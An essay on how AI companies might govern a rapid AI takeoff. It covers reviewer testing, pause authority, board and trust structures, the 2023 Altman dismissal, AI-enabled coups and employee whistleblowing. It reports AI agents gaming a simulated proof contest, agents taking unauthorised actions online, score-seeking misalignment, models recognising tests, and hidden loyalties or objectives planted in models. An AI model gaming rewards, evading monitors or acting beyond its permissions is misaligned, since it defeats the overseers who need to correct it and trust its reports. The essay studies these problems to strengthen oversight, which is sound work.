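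Whichever reviewers it uses, the company should test them by planting known faults. If staff slip 100 bad decisions a week into the queue and the AI reviewers catch 90, the company can estimate that they catch roughly 90% of faults. That estimate could be too high, because planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones and a capable model may recognise a test. It is still far better than assuming the reviewers work. Chan and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to use AI systems reliably for oversight, and note that recent generations have become harder to oversee.

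A company can slow its research without having to trust any AI system. In a September 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson proposed that each company should state how fast it could safely advance with its current safeguards, and raise that limit as the safeguards improved. He thought human approval could be a sensible bottleneck. In the table, people check half of the decisions, but the research takes ten times as long. A company could reduce the delay by slowing only the most consequential work, such as changes to training, and letting other experiments run. It could then raise the limit whenever its AI reviewers did well at finding the planted faults.

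### A warning nobody read in time

Detecting a fault doesn't help unless someone acts on it. Frontier describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent worked out how to get credit for proofs that proved nothing. Some agents copied the trick, and others recognised it as cheating and reported it. One sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The remaining contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, and the people in charge read the complaints only afterwards.

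This was a simulation in an isolated system that the organisers could safely let run, so half an hour isn't a forecast for a real research programme. The result is partly encouraging because some of the agents exposed the cheating, but the reporting arrangement failed. A company would have the same weakness if its AI reviewers found faults quickly but their reports had to wait for people to read them.

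OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If the alert is among the most urgent, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish whether it is a false alarm. Agents that think many times as fast as people could do a lot in that hour. Nolan reports that Anthropic has built a tool that automatically blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and then alerts a person.

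Blocking first will interrupt some harmless work, but staff can usually restart it without losing much. A sensible rule would let an AI reviewer pause the task it is reviewing and let only people restart it. The reviewer should not be able to pause anything else, because a misaligned one might use that power to hold up safety research.

### Who can stop the work

Pausing one task is much easier than halting a training run that a company has spent months preparing, and the companies treat the two differently.

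At OpenAI, the most urgent alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity". This is close to stop authority, because the teams themselves have the duty to pause. Nolan describes the pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own account people carry it out, so it might not happen if everyone hesitated.

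Executives keep control of the larger decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. Executives can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the executives' decisions. The group can therefore advise against continuing but can't make the company stop. In its section on responsibility for managing risk, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, names the subsidiaries that must comply with American and European rules but doesn't name anyone with the authority to halt a training run.

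At Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer and the chief executive share the final decision. Anthropic's governance rules don't cover disagreements between them, so it is unclear whether the officer could stop a run over the chief executive's objection. The safety review in Google DeepMind's framework comes before large-scale use, so it doesn't by itself give anyone the power to stop work already under way.

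OpenAI and Anthropic both paused important work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, and notes that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing once a model reached the Critical level for hacking. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

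Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in February but later paused anyway, so a company may stop without a rule that requires it. But both companies acted only after their agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework now that its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, where its rule starts to apply.

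### Why a veto may go unused

Under many plans for developing AI safely, a company uses each generation of models to help make the next one safe, and pauses if the next would be too dangerous. Raymond Arnold (2023), in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, argues that such a plan can fail even if the technical part works. At every generation, an indefinite pause has to be a real possibility, and everyone with power in the company has to consider readiness to stop one of their main duties.

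Arnold gives several reasons why this is difficult. People are slow to notice problems that would force them to abandon major plans. A pause also leaves staff with nothing to do. Their managers must either invent work for them, just when the managers most need to think, or risk staff continuing capability research unsupervised. Staff who fear for their jobs may press for an early restart, and researchers who disagree with the pause can leave and do the same work elsewhere. Engineers who have seen many pointless safety procedures may bypass the useful ones too. He concludes that whoever owns the process needs the chief executive's clear backing.

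Much of this is based on Arnold's experience as a manager. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence against it, since two large companies stopped valuable work for weeks. But those companies could cite public incidents as a reason. It would be much harder to halt a run because three reviewers had found something odd in its training data, and even harder to keep it halted without an end date.

Some obstacles to pausing are practical, and a company can remove them early. It can write down what each team will do during a pause and promise that nobody will lose their job over one. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first, so this work could restart while other projects waited. A company can also practise pausing, for example by halting a randomly chosen run every quarter and timing how long it takes. If reviewers have raised hundreds of concerns in a quarter and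 nobody has stopped anything, the board should find out why.

The habits take longer to build. Arnold cites a group of five hospitals that took about eight years to bring down its rate of serious accidents, and he isn't sure he believes even that figure. A company that waits until it notices a takeoff to start building a culture of stopping will probably be too late.

### Checking the reviewers

A safety team that designs the monitoring and picks the reviewers is badly placed to judge whether either is effective. Many banks address a similar problem with "three lines of defence". The managers who take risks must also control them. A separate risk department sets limits and challenges the managers. Internal auditors then check whether both groups do what they claim, and report to the board instead of the executives. In an AI company, these roles would belong to the research teams, the safety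 team and a small audit team.

The auditors wouldn't need to understand a model better than the safety team does. They could ask for a list of every run in which a model used tools and compare it with the list of monitored runs. At OpenAI, that comparison would have exposed a gap before July. They could also have a different reviewer recheck 50 approved decisions.

There are good arguments against adding another layer. Auditors with enough technical skill are scarce, and moving four of the 40 reviewers into audit would mean 100 fewer checks a week. Each group might also become careless because it expects the next one to catch its mistakes. An audit is probably still worthwhile if it measures how many faults the reviewers miss, but not if it only confirms that people filled in the forms.

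Existing reviews are also slow. Anthropic regularly reviews internally how it implements its policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside review that focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In a 17.5-month takeoff, a yearly review might happen only once. Auditors would need to work continuously, on small samples.

### Getting AI labour and chips for safety

A company with millions of AI researchers could put an enormous amount of labour into safety. On the earlier estimate for OpenAI, a tenth of its AI labour would equal 2 million researchers. In the talk, Davidson urged companies to commit to using abundant AI labour to reduce risk, partly to show competitors that they were acting responsibly.

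OpenAI's history is a reason to be wary of such promises. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed the team among those that would recommend safeguards. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, which dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

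OpenAI's promise would have weakened even if the company had kept it, because it covered only a share of the chips the company had on a fixed date. If a company doubles its computing power every year, 20% of the original stock is only 1.25% of the total after four years. A better promise would reserve a share of the chips in use each week, and the company could use its ledger of computing jobs to check that it was keeping the promise. In a software-only takeoff, that share would support more research as software improved.

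A company can also close a team that its rules still depend on. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Three months earlier, OpenAI's governance framework had listed the head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to the framework. The other groups may do the work just as well, but a company should name the new owner of each duty on the day it closes a team.

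Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is charged with ensuring that the company's scaling policy gets enough resources. The company also keeps a roadmap of safety goals, partly to protect work that can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Neither guarantees safety research a fixed share of the company's chips.

People couldn't direct 2 million AI researchers one at a time. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes that lead agents compete for a limited pool of computing power through calls for proposals, reviews and grants, while a human governs by deciding how to divide it. A safety team might then decide on 25 grants a week instead of thousands of experiments. But a grant application describes what the agents plan to do, so people would still have to check some of what they did.

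### Whether automated safety research can keep up

Safety research could keep up during a takeoff if AI speeds it up as much as everything else. Chan and colleagues cite an April 2026 study, *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, on how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. AI systems working autonomously produced better solutions to this safety problem than human experts did. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, which would help a safety team use its computing power well. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

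These are real successes, but AI does best on problems with a clear measure of success, and many safety problems don't have one. Nolan reports that Redwood Research described the behaviour of the OpenAI agents in July as score-seeking misalignment and found no sign of a longer-term scheme. Agents with that fault could raise their score on a safety problem without making any model safer, much as the conference agents got credit for empty proofs. A company can make this harder by keeping some tests secret from the agents and having people reproduce the most important results.

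Human review would then become the slowest step. If AI agents do ten weeks of safety research in one week, they will do another 20 weeks' worth while people spend two weeks checking a single result. A safety team could therefore prioritize problems whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. If an AI claims to have found a way past a monitor, a person can test it within minutes, but checking an AI's argument that the next model is trustworthy could take months.

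## Giving boards and trustees a real check on the executives

At OpenAI and Anthropic, safety staff can pause some work, but executives have the final say on most large decisions. The legal power to overrule those executives belongs to the board, but most directors have other jobs, rely on the executives for nearly everything they know about the company, and meet about four times a year. Such a board may be too slow for a takeoff. Worse, an executive could use the takeoff to escape the board's control altogether.

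### What a board can do and how quickly

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts the board in charge of a corporation's business. A majority of directors can normally dismiss the chief executive at any time without giving a reason. The board can withhold money from a project and require executives to get its approval before they start a large training run or use a new model for research. Each director may inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. Directors can meet by telephone and delegate most of their powers to a committee. If the bylaws allow meetings at short notice, a board could lawfully dismiss a chief executive the same day it learned of a problem.

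Carrying out such a decision takes longer. Directors can order a pause within an hour, but engineers have to implement it, and the directors need a way to check that they did. A board can't recall weights that someone has already copied, or easily find every change that a suspended model has made to its successor. Finding a new chief executive usually takes months, so the board also needs an interim one who understands the systems. If executives refuse to hand over records, a director can sue, but even a fast lawsuit would probably outlast a two-week window.

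Directors also have a duty to keep themselves informed. In 2021 a Delaware court let Boeing's shareholders sue its directors over their oversight of the 737 MAX, after two of the planes had crashed. The judge noted that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for hearing about it, so the directors relied on what managers chose to report. They later settled for $237.5 million. An AI company's directors could face a similar suit if they never set up a way to hear about dangerous models. The suit would come years too late to affect a takeoff, but the prospect of one gives directors a good reason to arrange the reporting now.

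### Who appoints the directors

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The table shows who could remove the person running each company's AI work, and who could then replace the people who made that decision.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove its head | The company's board | The company's board | Google's chief executive |
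| Who can replace those decision-makers | A non-profit foundation | A trust for most seats, the co-founders for the rest | Alphabet's board |
| Separate safety body at board level | Foundation committee with power over releases | Committee of two directors | No comparable public body |

OpenAI's structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose its reorganisation. Under the terms that Delaware published, the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but isn't one of the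 company's directors.

These terms are strong, but they expressly let the committee halt only releases, so they have the same gap as other release rules. The committee could still demand other safeguards, though executives could dispute whether an order to stop internal research counts as one. The foundation's independence was also limited, because nearly the same people, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on both boards when OpenAI completed the reorganisation.

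Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Under the prospectus it filed in October, *Form S-1* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold another, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the public shareholders' votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share disappears once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

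The trustees have no financial reason to favour speed. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined them in July, Anthropic (2026) stressed that they hold no equity. But their power is indirect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, while Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that under the prospectus, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be true if the trustees act by changing the directors. To halt a training run this way, they would have to hear about it, try to persuade the current directors and, if that failed, agree on replacements and wait for the new board to vote. If each of these four steps took two days, the process would take eight days, more than half of a two-week window.

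An empty seat can weaken the trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company's seven-seat board in early October. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The trust's fourth seat was vacant, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties. If the trust's three directors had voted to dismiss him and the other three had voted against, he could apparently have cast the deciding vote. Anthropic has since rewritten its charter for the listing, so the rule may have changed. Still, trustees who leave a seat empty for even a few months may give up their majority in the most important vote, the one on whether to dismiss the chief executive.

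Other people may also be able to overrule the trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes an original design that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the concern that this gave investors the real power. loops found no such override in the company's charter and presumes it is in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees vote with them. On that reading, the trust is fairly well protected from outside investors but much less so from the founders it is supposed to check.

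The executives also have some influence over who joins the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic uses an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominations and governance committee. The safety and risk committee consists of Liddell, a former White House official, and Narasimhan, who also runs the drug company Novartis. Both came to the board through the trust, which helps their independence, but neither has a background in AI research.

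Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answers to Google's chief executive, who answers to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half its votes and could replace that board if they agreed. Google promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but never said publicly who sat on it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's long negotiations for more independence had failed. Alphabet's directors would have to follow a takeoff while overseeing search, advertising and cloud computing. Unlike the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, however, Hassabis has a full-time boss who can overrule him the same day.

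### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors tried to use their most important power, which was to fire the chief executive. A non-profit board of six then controlled the company, and investors had no vote on its members. OpenAI had advised investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman as board chair. The four were OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They gave the public almost no explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

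Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, learned of Altman's firing only shortly before the announcement. Investors spent the weekend pressing for his return. On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

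Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. The old board did win some concessions. Altman agreed to an investigation and didn't get his board seat back until March 2024.

The directors gave way on Altman's dismissal because OpenAI couldn't operate without its staff, most of whom were ready to leave with him. No court overturned the dismissal. The board kept its legal authority for all four days, but by about the third it no longer controlled the company in practice.

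The directors could have avoided some of their problems. They had no explanation they were willing to publish and no successor whom staff would accept. OpenAI had two interim chief executives in three days, and the first, Mira Murati, signed the letter asking for Altman's return. The board had also warned almost none of the people whose support it would need. Warning them would have risked Altman finding out and organising sooner, but a board can at least write its statement and choose an interim chief executive in secret.

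It is less clear how a board would fare if it dismissed an executive over a dangerous model. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode and, according to OpenAI's summary, found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. The review concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision to dismiss him. Stokel-Walker says the events are still contested. If the directors had been able to show staff an alarming test result, far more employees might have been willing to stay.

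OpenAI has since enlarged its board, created the safety committee and given the foundation its present powers, but the pressures that defeated the old board remain. Microsoft held about 27% of the company after the 2025 reorganisation, slightly more than the foundation, and employees still hold valuable shares. Anthropic's employees now have a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, staff at a company in a similar crisis could help defeat the trustees by voting, without having to threaten to resign.

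The length of the crisis also matters, because four days is more than a quarter of the time the tenth doubling takes in the 17.5-month case. While directors and executives argued about who was in charge, AI systems doing research could keep improving their successors unless someone had already paused them.

### Five or six meetings

A board that meets quarterly would meet five or six times during a 17.5-month takeoff. In the table, the board first meets three months into the takeoff and every three months after that.

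| Month | Software efficiency (start = 1) | Gain since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 3, first meeting | 1.7 | 1.7 times |
| 6, second meeting | 3.0 | 1.8 times |
| 9, third meeting | 6.5 | 2.1 times |
| 12, fourth meeting | 18 | 2.8 times |
| 15, fifth meeting | 86 | 4.8 times |
| 17.5, no meeting | 1,024 | 12 times |

The first three meetings would feel fairly normal. By the fifth, the directors would know that something extraordinary was happening, but they would probably still underestimate what came next. If they expected efficiency to grow 4.8-fold again in the following quarter, they would plan for about 410 by their next meeting, but the company would pass 1,000 two weeks before then.

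On this schedule, the last three doublings all fall between two meetings. If the meeting dates were random, the chance of this would be about 36%. The board would also be working from old data. If the data in its papers were three weeks old, the papers for the fifth meeting would describe software about two-thirds as efficient as what the company was then running.

Quarterly meetings are less of a problem if AI researchers duplicate much of each other's work. In the 30-month version of the same case, the board would meet about ten times, including at least twice during the last three doublings. A company can't know beforehand which version it will get, and directors who have always met quarterly may find it hard to meet more often if it turns out to be the fast one.

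### Making the board faster and better informed

The simplest remedy is to tie board meetings to progress. The board could pass a standing resolution to meet within three days whenever software efficiency has doubled since its last discussion, or whenever two of the three indicators described earlier show acceleration. In the 17.5-month case, the last three of these meetings would be 24, 19 and 15 days apart, which is demanding but possible for people with other jobs. Some meetings would be false alarms, and some directors would probably resent flying in to discuss a measurement error. The staff who measure progress should send their results directly to the board, so that an executive can't delay a meeting by holding them back.

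A meeting is not much use if the research continues by default whatever the directors do. The board could instead approve research on future models for a limited time, say until the next doubling, after which approval would lapse unless the board voted to renew it. An absent or divided board would then stop the work instead of permitting it. But a storm or a missed call could idle thousands of harmless experiments, so the lapse should cover only the use of the newest models to build their successors. Renewal could also become a formality, and directors who have renewed ten times without asking for a change are probably not reviewing anything.

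In an emergency, a small committee can act faster than a full board, but its speed depends on its size and how many members must take part. Suppose each member can join a call within two hours 80% of the time. A committee of two that needs both members could act within two hours only 64% of the time, while a committee of five that needs any three could do so 94% of the time. This calculation assumes that members' absences are independent, which they won't be at times like Christmas, when many people are away. Letting one member act alone would be faster still, but it would give a lot of power to whichever member was reached first.

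The committee can only use powers that the board has given it in advance. These could include pausing an internal model, freezing the computing budget for a training run, suspending an executive's access to the systems, and appointing an interim chief executive from an agreed list. Shareholders will reasonably worry that three people could panic and stop a company worth over a trillion dollars. One safeguard is to require the full board to review every pause within a week. Another is to let the committee stop work but not start any. The board should also tell the engineers who control the systems about the committee's powers, because an engineer who has never heard of the committee will probably phone the chief executive before obeying it.

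Information is the hardest part to fix. In Toner's account, the old OpenAI board learned about the company's most important product on social media. A board could receive the ledger of computing jobs, the incident log, the list of models in internal use and the results of capability tests directly, at the same time as the executives. The head of safety could brief the committee every month without any other executive in the room. Executives will object that directors may misread raw data and that staff who lose an argument will take it to the board. Both will sometimes happen, and more copies of sensitive material also make a leak more likely. But a board that sees only finished presentations can't tell an honest summary from a selective one. Anthropic showed this problem when it described its rate of acceleration rather differently in public and in private.

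Someone overseeing the executives also has to understand the data. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to Lichtenberg, the four trustees serving in October were Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and the heads of a health charity and a national security think tank. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is fair, though it isn't obvious that a trust full of machine-learning researchers would be better at standing up to a chief executive.

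A board or trust that lacks technical knowledge can hire two or three full-time advisers, paid from its own budget and holding no shares in the company. They could read the logs, question researchers and use the newest model themselves. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care. Suitable people are scarce, and many will have worked for the company or hope to work there one day. The board might also begin to defer to its advisers instead of using its own judgement. It could reduce these risks by appointing advisers for fixed terms and barring them from joining the company for a year afterwards.

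Finally, the directors can practise handling a crisis. An exercise might start on a Friday evening with a message from the measurement team that progress has tripled, followed by a call from the chief executive saying the figure is wrong. The directors would have three hours to find out who is right and decide what to do. At least one exercise should have the chief executive acting wrongly, so the executives can't write that one. Each exercise would take every director perhaps a day, and some will be embarrassing. They would also expose simple failures, such as a committee member who can't log in, or bylaws that require two days' notice for a meeting.

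### Leaders who use the takeoff for themselves

All of these remedies depend on the executives obeying the board. A chief executive with exclusive control of superhuman AI might not have to. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power over a country, including an established democracy. The paper sees this risk from leaders of AI companies, as well as from heads of state and military officials.

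Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, begins by asking Davidson how people stage coups without AI. An ordinary coup needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working, so it can fail if enough of them refuse. Similarly, a company executive who wants to do something outrageous needs engineers who are willing to build it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this protection.

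One is that leaders replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them. A government could do this with soldiers and officials, and a company could do it with researchers, security staff and lawyers. In the 2023 crisis, Altman won because OpenAI needed its employees. Once AI systems do all the research, a letter from 700 employees might not matter much, whichever side it supports. Whoever held the passwords and could give the AI systems orders would have control. That could help a board, because a dismissed chief executive could no longer take the workforce to Microsoft. But if the AI workforce obeyed only the chief executive, the board could find it impossible to dismiss him.

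Another risk is that someone builds hidden loyalties into the AI systems. A model might behave normally in every test while secretly serving one person's interests. If the company's models train their successors, it could pass that loyalty on to each new generation. If governments and armies later adopted those systems, the person would have agents in many institutions without anyone there having agreed to it. Today, an executive would probably need help from several engineers to do this, and any of them might talk. If AI did the engineering, the executive could be the only person who had to know.

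The last is exclusive access. A few leaders could keep the best systems for strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design to themselves while everyone else used much weaker ones. Chan and colleagues make the general point that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. They mention targeted persuasion of key decision-makers as one danger, and a company's directors would be obvious targets. An executive could ask the newest model to predict how each director will vote and to write whatever is most likely to change their minds, and the directors might just think he had become unusually convincing.

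A takeover of a country by an AI company still seems unlikely. Software can't occupy buildings, so the plotters would need robots, an army that already relied on their systems, or many human allies. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of AI capabilities to other actors could help preserve checks on power, and a lead of a few months might not be enough to overcome a state. But a company's leader could do great harm without overthrowing a government. Using the same methods to deceive a board for six months would require far less, and could leave the company with no effective oversight for the whole window.

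In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a person who uses AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power instead, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. This is plausible, since someone hiding a plan from the safety team can't ask that team to check the model carrying it out. This risk gives even a selfish executive a reason to keep the usual checks in place.

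### Checks on insiders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose checks that mostly work by letting more than one group see and use the AI systems. They want developers to publish the rules their systems follow, and to train the systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the company's own leaders. Auditors would search models for hidden loyalties. Developers would also give several independent groups access to powerful capabilities, and share information about what the systems can do and how the company is using its computing power.

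A company's rules against misuse must cover the internal versions of its models, because an executive would have no reason to use the version customers get. The weak point is helpful-only models, which refuse nothing and which researchers need for some tests. The company could require two people from different departments to approve each use of these models, and could send the logs to the board's advisers. An executive who wanted to misuse one would then need an accomplice, and would leave a record that he couldn't delete alone.

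Auditors can find some hidden goals, but the evidence comes from easy cases. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. So auditors should insist on full access. However, the teams knew they were looking for something, and the model was far less capable than one late in a takeoff would be. Auditors would do better to look for evidence left when someone inserted a secret loyalty, such as unexplained training data or a computing job that nobody will admit to owning.

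The company also needs to decide whom its AI systems should obey when its leaders disagree. Suppose a board dismisses the chief executive, as OpenAI's did, but 30,000 research agents still accept his instructions. They will keep doing so until someone changes their permissions, and he could order them to prevent that change. A sensible rule would have the agents save their work and stop when they receive an authenticated notice of a dispute from the board's committee. They would take no new instructions from either side until the company had confirmed who was in charge. An intruder who forged such a notice could shut down the company's research for a day, so the notice should require at least two members' keys. That risk is worth accepting if the agents would otherwise obey whichever side instructed them first.

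### Whether a stronger board only moves the power

A critic could say that this only replaces one small group with a smaller one. The emergency committee would have perhaps five members, none of them elected by the public. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, according to loops, and a commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites a report that the company's executives picked the first five. If the directors had the passwords, the private data and their own superhuman advisers, they would be as well placed to misuse them as the chief executive had been.

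The objection is right about any board that takes over running the company, but it is much weaker against a board that can only stop things. To seize power, a person has to get AI systems to do a great deal of work, and a committee that can pause research but not direct it can't order that work. Its members could still threaten a pause to get something they want, or hand the lead to a rival by stopping at the wrong moment. Those are serious abuses, but the company could recover from them by replacing the committee. It might not be able to recover after an executive had used the systems to entrench himself.

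For the same reason, the people who can halt the work should not be the people who control the AI systems, and neither group should choose the other. Anthropic partly follows this principle, since the trust selects most of the directors and the founders run the company. It would follow the principle better if the founders and employees could not overrule the trust, and if executives had no part in nominating directors. But trustees whom nobody could remove would also be a danger, especially if they were foolish or corrupt. Requiring a court or a public official to approve any change to the trust would be a reasonable compromise. OpenAI already has a modest version of this, because it made its commitments to two attorneys general and can't quietly drop them.

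Dividing power between groups helps only while their interests differ. Directors and executives might agree that their company should use its lead to dominate its competitors or decide everyone else's future, and they might sincerely believe this was responsible. A board vote would then make the plan look legitimate without making it safer, and the only people left to object would be employees who knew about it and any outsiders they could tell.

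## Keeping employees able to object

During a secret takeoff, perhaps a few dozen employees would know what the newest model could do and what the executives planned to use it for. Directors and officials could act on a danger only if one of those employees told them about it. So it matters a great deal whether an engineer expects to be fired for asking why someone switched off a monitor.

### From a question to a public warning

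The table lists eight ways to object, starting with the mildest. The speeds and effects are rough estimates. The protection column describes the United States, where an employer can normally fire employees for any reason that isn't illegal.

| Act | Speed | Protection | Likely effect within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a question | Minutes | Little beyond a manager's goodwill | Large if executives missed something, small if they have already decided |
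| Recording dissent | A day | Little, unless the note reports a legal violation or a covered danger | Small at first, but executives can't later claim ignorance |
| Using an internal channel | A day to file, weeks for an answer | Good in California for some reports | Could pause a model if someone with stop authority reads the report |
| Refusing work | Immediate | Good in California if the work is illegal, otherwise weak | Delays a task until someone else does it |
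| Collective letter | Days to weeks | Partial, mainly for letters about working conditions | Can change a policy if the signatories are hard to replace |
| Resignation | Immediate | Free to leave, but leavers usually forfeit unvested shares | Publicity within days, but one critic fewer inside |
| Protected disclosure to authorities | Days to file, weeks for action | Strongest, if the person, subject and recipient all qualify | Could lead to an emergency order |
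| Public disclosure | Hours | Weakest | Wide attention, uncertain action |

An employee who gave each of these acts two weeks to work would need 16 weeks, three more than a three-month window allows. The mild ones are still worth trying first, because they take only hours to carry out and let the objector keep the job and access to the facts. But staff need to decide early how long they will wait for an answer.

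### What objections have achieved

Employees can raise a valid concern without changing what the company does. In a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October, 20 House Democrats cited a New York Times account of two OpenAI employees who warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that they needed quick tests to keep the releases on schedule (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI has since replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If both accounts are right, the two employees had found a gap that better monitoring could have closed.

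Contracts can also keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back any such shares. Within a week of the report, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise.

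The next month, thirteen people, mostly current and former OpenAI employees, published a letter asking for a "right to warn". The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that they accused AI companies of retaliating against staff who spoke out. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it mostly covers illegal conduct, and many dangerous uses of AI were legal. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts, and not retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. California adopted parts of this more than a year later, but a law that took that long would come too late in a three-month takeoff.

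Letters can work faster when staff ask their employer for something specific. In April 2018, thousands of Google employees objected in a letter to Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google told staff on 1 June that it wouldn't renew the contract. But it didn't stop the work immediately, and it badly needed to keep these employees.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, was broader. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

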